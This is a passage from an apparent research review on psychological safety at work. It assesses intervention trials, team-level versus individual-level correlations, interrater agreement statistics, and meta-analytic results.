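Employees in the Needs group also agreed more strongly that their workplace encouraged them to find better ways of doing things. Fernández Castro writes that encouragement to take informed risks rose significantly too, but the results table shows an estimate of 1.1 points, which is not statistically significant. The effects on staff turnover were not significant either. The trial had no objective measure of performance, partly because new medicines take years to develop and partly because the teams did such different work.

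Kobayashi (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying*, tested a training session for ordinary employees in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole groups rather than individuals. The trial covered 368 staff at a pharmaceutical plant in Japan, with five departments in the training group and nine in the control group. Psychologists ran a single three-hour session on reframing unhelpful thoughts, relaxing, and speaking assertively, for example when making a difficult request. Participants received a review video about a month later.

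Six months after the session, safety with supervisors had risen from 4.69 to 4.91 in the trained departments, and safety with the team from 4.68 to 4.94. Each gain is about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22 and 0.20). In the control departments, these scores fell from 4.86 to 4.56 and from 4.97 to 4.75. About half of the difference between the groups therefore comes from a decline among people who had no training. The trained departments also started lower, so some of the change may just be both groups moving back towards a common average.

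The training had no detectable effect on how safe people felt with colleagues, and it didn't reduce reports of bullying behaviour, such as violence or pointless assignments. But reports of what Kobayashi calls bullying situations, such as superiors intimidating their subordinates, fell in the trained departments and rose in the others. Work engagement held steady after the training and fell in the control group from 2.56 to 2.20 on a scale of 0 to 6, although the difference between these trends was not quite statistically significant (p = .053).

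People in the same department share a boss and a workload, so 368 employees in 14 departments provide less information than 368 unrelated people would. Kobayashi says the analysis adjusted for this, but describes a model that allows for differences between individuals and does not mention differences between departments. If the model left those out, the results look more certain than they are. Employees also reported every outcome themselves, knowing whether they had received the training.

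### From safer teams to better performance

Together, the trials are reasonable evidence that employers can raise reported safety modestly. They can't show that higher safety improves performance, because neither measured performance. Even with that data, it would be hard to tell whether safety itself caused any improvement, because the trials randomly assigned who received the email or the training, not who felt safe.

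At Sandoz, for instance, the Needs guide led to more one-to-one meetings and better ratings of managers, as well as more safety. Employees may have tried new things because their manager encouraged them to in those meetings, whether or not they felt safer. Kobayashi tried to trace the path statistically and concluded that the training raised safety, which then made people more willing to consult others about problems. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. The training also taught people how to consult others, so they might have done so more even without feeling safer.

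A trial could still test whether programmes like these improve performance by any route, but it would probably have to be very large. Sanner and Bunderson found a corrected correlation of .32 between safety and performance in teams. If that correlation were entirely causal, emails that raised safety by 14% of a standard deviation would raise performance by about 4.5% of one (.14 × .32). To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, researchers would need nearly 8,000 teams in each group, and the Sandoz trial had fewer than 200. They would need fewer if they had good data on earlier performance, or a programme that raised safety much more.

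## Whether findings about individuals hold for teams

The correlation of .43 between psychological safety and task performance comes from comparing individual employees. A company that wants to know whether its psychologically safer teams perform better would have to compare teams, and the result may be different.

A person's sense of safety is a belief about what would happen if they took a risk. A nurse may feel able to report an error because she gets on well with her manager, while the rest of her team keep quiet. Her team would then lack the shared belief that Edmondson defined. Homology is the assumption that a relationship found at one level, such as individuals, also holds at another, such as teams.

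### An example with two teams

Suppose two teams of three people rate their psychological safety on a seven-point scale, and a supervisor rates each person's performance on another seven-point scale.

| | Safety scores | Performance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Team B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

Within each team, members who feel safer always perform better, with a correlation of 1. Team B feels much safer than team A, but the two teams perform equally well on average. Someone who pooled all six people without recording their teams would find a correlation of .63 and might wrongly conclude that team B performs better.

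The pooled correlation is a mixture of the correlation between team averages and the correlation among teammates:

pooled r = r between teams × √(S × P) + r within teams × √((1 − S) × (1 − P))

S is the share of the variance in safety that lies between teams, and P is the same share for performance. Here S is .60 and P is zero. The pooled correlation is therefore √.40, or .63, and comes entirely from differences among teammates.

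Real teams usually differ less in safety than these two. In *A question of time*, team membership explained 14% to 26% of the variance in psychological safety, depending on the survey date. If it explained 20% of the variance in both safety and performance, the pooled correlation would be one-fifth of the between-team correlation plus four-fifths of the within-team correlation. A within-team correlation of .44 would then be enough to produce the raw individual-level correlation of .35, even if safer teams performed no better than others.

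### Averaging members' answers

Researchers usually calculate a team's score by averaging its members' scores. If two members score 1 and two score 7, the average is 4, although no member scored close to 4. Researchers therefore check whether members agree before averaging their scores, as *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) explains.

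The most common agreement statistic, r<sub>wg</sub>, compares the variance of teammates' answers with the variance that random answers would have:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − (variance of the team's answers / variance of random answers)

An r<sub>wg</sub> of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the answers vary as much as random ones. If people chose at random among m options, the variance would be (m² − 1)/12, which is 4 on a seven-point scale. Team A's safety scores have a variance of 1, so its r<sub>wg</sub> is 1 − 1/4, or .75.

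The next table adds three other common statistics. *From intention to perception*, a study of leadership, cites the minimum shown for ICC(1), the intraclass correlation that Edmondson used. *The ripple effect of strain in times of change*, a study of managers' exhaustion, cites the minimum shown for ICC(2).

| Statistic | What it measures | Usual standard | Safety in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
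| r<sub>wg</sub> | How much less a team's answers vary than random ones | At least .70 | .75 in each team |
| Average deviation | Average distance of members' answers from the team's average | At most 1.17 on a seven-point scale | .67 in each team |
| ICC(1) | Share of the variance in people's answers that lies between teams | Above .05 | .63 |
| ICC(2) | Reliability of the team averages | At least .60 | .83 |

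(ICC(1) is slightly higher than the .60 above because it adjusts for the small numbers of teams and members.)

The performance scores in the example also have an r<sub>wg</sub> of .75, but their ICC(1) is negative because the team averages are identical. Teammates can agree even when their team does not differ from others, so researchers generally report both kinds of statistic.

These standards are weaker than they look. O'Neill traces the .70 rule to "no more than a phone call" in 1987. The usual formula for questionnaires with several items also gives higher values as the number of items rises, even if people agree no more closely on each item. When answers vary three-quarters as much as random ones, r<sub>wg</sub> is .40 with two items, .63 with five and .77 with ten. With seven items, the length of Edmondson's questionnaire, it is exactly .70, so a team could pass even though its members'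 answers were only a little more alike than random ones.

Researchers also have some freedom in deciding when scores can be averaged. *The ripple effect of strain in times of change* gives an ICC(2) for psychological safety of 0.036, far below the standard, although this may be a misprint for 0.36. The researchers averaged the scores anyway, noting that r<sub>wg</sub> was high and that many scholars consider the ICC(2) cut-off arbitrary. Even when average agreement is acceptable, members of some teams may disagree. In *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action*, which concerns safety from accidents, the average r<sub>wg</sub> for team safety climate was .72, but 39% of the teams were below .70.

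The wording of the questions also matters. Lee points out in a University of Western Ontario thesis that Edmondson's scale mixes statements about the individual with statements about the team. Wallace, Edwards and colleagues (2016) compared the two kinds of wording in *Change the Referent?*, a meta-analysis of organisational climate, or employees' shared perceptions of how their workplace operates. Average responses to statements about the group predicted performance better, while average responses to statements about the individual predicted job attitudes better. If the same is true of psychological safety, a mixed scale may underestimate how strongly a team's shared belief is related to its performance.

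Averaging members' ratings discards information about how much they disagree, which may also be informative. In *Safe Among the Unsafe* (2023), Fyhn and colleagues surveyed 160 management teams and found that safety was more strongly related to performance in teams whose members agreed about how safe the team was.

### The meta-analytic results for teams

Frazier and colleagues pooled the team studies separately. The table sets their corrected correlations for teams beside those for individuals.

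| Outcome | Individuals (ρ) | Teams (ρ) | 95% interval for teams | Team samples | Number of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | .43 | .29 | .20 to .38 | 33 | 2,802 |
| Learning behaviour | .62 | .52 | .44 to .60 | 21 | 1,686 |
| Information sharing | .52 | .50 | .32 to .67 | 9 | 644 |
| Creativity | .13 | .29 | .14 to .44 | 8 | 841 |
| Engagement | .45 | .44 | .17 to .70 | 4 | 264 |
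| Satisfaction | .53 | .69 | .42 to .97 | 4 | 299 |

Safer teams tend to learn more and perform better, so the two-team example does not describe the typical study. But the correlation with performance is noticeably lower for teams than for individuals, corresponding to 8% of the variance instead of 18%. Creativity is barely related to safety among individuals, but among teams it correlates with safety as strongly as performance does. Satisfaction has the highest correlation, but it is based on only four samples and the interval is very wide.

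The factors assumed to produce safety seem to be related to it about as strongly in teams as in individuals. Good relations with a leader correlate with safety at .39 in teams and .44 in individuals, and peer support correlates with it at .57 in teams and .62 in individuals. Frazier and colleagues had too few team studies to examine commitment or citizenship behaviour. They also could not test whether safety helps predict a team's performance after accounting for its engagement.

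The corrected team correlations may be too low. Frazier and colleagues describe correcting only for inconsistency between questionnaire items, but a team's average is also unreliable if its few members disagree. ICC(2), which measures the reliability of team averages, was only .37 to .58 for psychological safety in *A question of time*. Correcting safety with an ICC(2) of .50, and leaving the correction for performance roughly as it was, would raise the correlation with team performance from .29 to about .37.

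### Testing whether the levels match

Frazier and colleagues tested homology, meaning whether relationships are similar for individuals and teams. For each of 13 relationships, they ran a regression with each study's correlation as the outcome and its level (individual or team) as the predictor. None of the 13 differences between levels was statistically significant. They also ranked the relationships from weakest to strongest at each level. The rank correlation between the two levels was .86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

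Frazier and colleagues considered three versions of homology between the individual and team levels. In the strictest, relationships are the same size at both levels. In a looser version, the sizes differ but the relative pattern is the same. In the loosest, only the pattern of significant results has to match. They concluded that their evidence best fits the strictest version.

But a non-significant difference is not evidence that the correlations are equal, especially when the estimates are imprecise. For engagement, with four team samples, the difference was .06 with a standard error of .11. The 95% interval runs from about −.16 to .28, so the correlation could be much higher in teams than in individuals, or somewhat lower. A better test would set a limit in advance for what counts as a negligible difference, then check whether the whole interval falls inside it. If the limit were .10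 in either direction, none of the 13 comparisons would pass.

The rank correlation can't show that the correlations are equal in size either, since it would be a perfect 1 even if every correlation were half as large in teams. It also seems to depend on three conflict measures included in the regressions, which one would expect to correlate negatively with safety at both levels. The ten broad categories that appear in the main results for both levels have a rank correlation of only about .70, and adding the three conflict measures at the bottom of both lists raises it to .86.

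The most puzzling comparison is task performance, where the pooled correlations differ by .14 but the regression puts the difference at −.01, with an interval from about −.15 to .13. One possible reason is that Frazier and colleagues weighted the samples differently in the two analyses. They weighted the pooled averages by sample size, so large samples dominated. For the regressions they used a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to vary from one setting to another and so gives the samples more equal weight. If a sample of 900 people has a correlation of .60 and a sample of 100 has one of .20, the average is .56 when weighted by size and .40 when both count equally.

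Something like this may have happened with the four individual-level samples from countries high in uncertainty avoidance. Their corrected correlation between safety and performance was .78, compared with .29 in the 13 samples from other countries. The four include 31% of the people but are only 24% of the samples. Based on those two averages, weighting all 17 samples equally would lower the overall correlation only from .44 to about .41. Weighting could explain the whole gap only if it also mattered within the two groups of countries or among the team studies, for example because smaller team studies found higher correlations. The published figures don't show whether it did. Part of the gap may also come from the correction for unreliability, since the raw correlations differ by only .11.

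The .29 in the other 13 samples is the same as the figure for teams. The apparent difference between individuals and teams may therefore be a difference between countries, but we can't tell without knowing where the team studies took place. The individual and team results come from different studies, which may also differ in the kind of work or in who rated performance. Frazier and colleagues have good evidence that safety is positively related to much the same things at both levels, but not that the relationships are equally strong.

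### Individual and shared perceptions in the same units

Measuring both levels in the same workplaces avoids this problem. Domingo, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *I Feel Safe, Do We?*, did so with 478 healthcare professionals in 78 hospital units. They examined whether the relationship between psychological empowerment (motivation that comes from feeling in control of one's work) and later individual performance depended on psychological safety.

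More empowered people performed better than less empowered people where psychological safety was relatively high, but worse where it was relatively low. Domingo and colleagues separated each person's own perception of the unit's safety from the perception its members shared, and only the shared perception changed how empowerment related to performance. On this evidence, a nurse who felt safe in a unit where colleagues did not would gain no performance benefit from feeling empowered.

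If that is right, surveys of individuals can miss something important about teams. But the outcome was still each person's performance rather than the team's, and the null result for individual perceptions could again reflect limited precision. The finding is also about how safety changes the relationship between other variables, and individual perceptions may still matter directly. In *Inclusive Leadership and Innovative Performance*, psychological safety predicted how innovative employees were both when the researchers compared teammates and when they compared teams.

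### Whole organisations

Evidence about organisations is much scarcer, and Frazier and colleagues give no separate results for them. In an early study of firms, *Innovation is not enough*, Baer and Frese (2003) examined 47 mid-sized German companies. They tested whether firms benefit more from process innovations (deliberate changes to how they produce goods or deliver services) when employees feel safe and take the initiative.

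Baer and Frese studied 47 firms and found that those with stronger climates for psychological safety and initiative did better at achieving their goals. These firms also had better returns on assets (profit relative to what a firm owns), after the researchers allowed for earlier returns. Both climates also affected how process innovations related to performance. Financial returns are a more demanding test than a supervisor's opinion, and allowing for earlier returns makes it less likely that past success explains the result. But with 47 firms, a simple correlation has to reach about .29 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size gives little information about how large the relationship is. Higgins and colleagues found no such benefit in their much larger study of New York schools.
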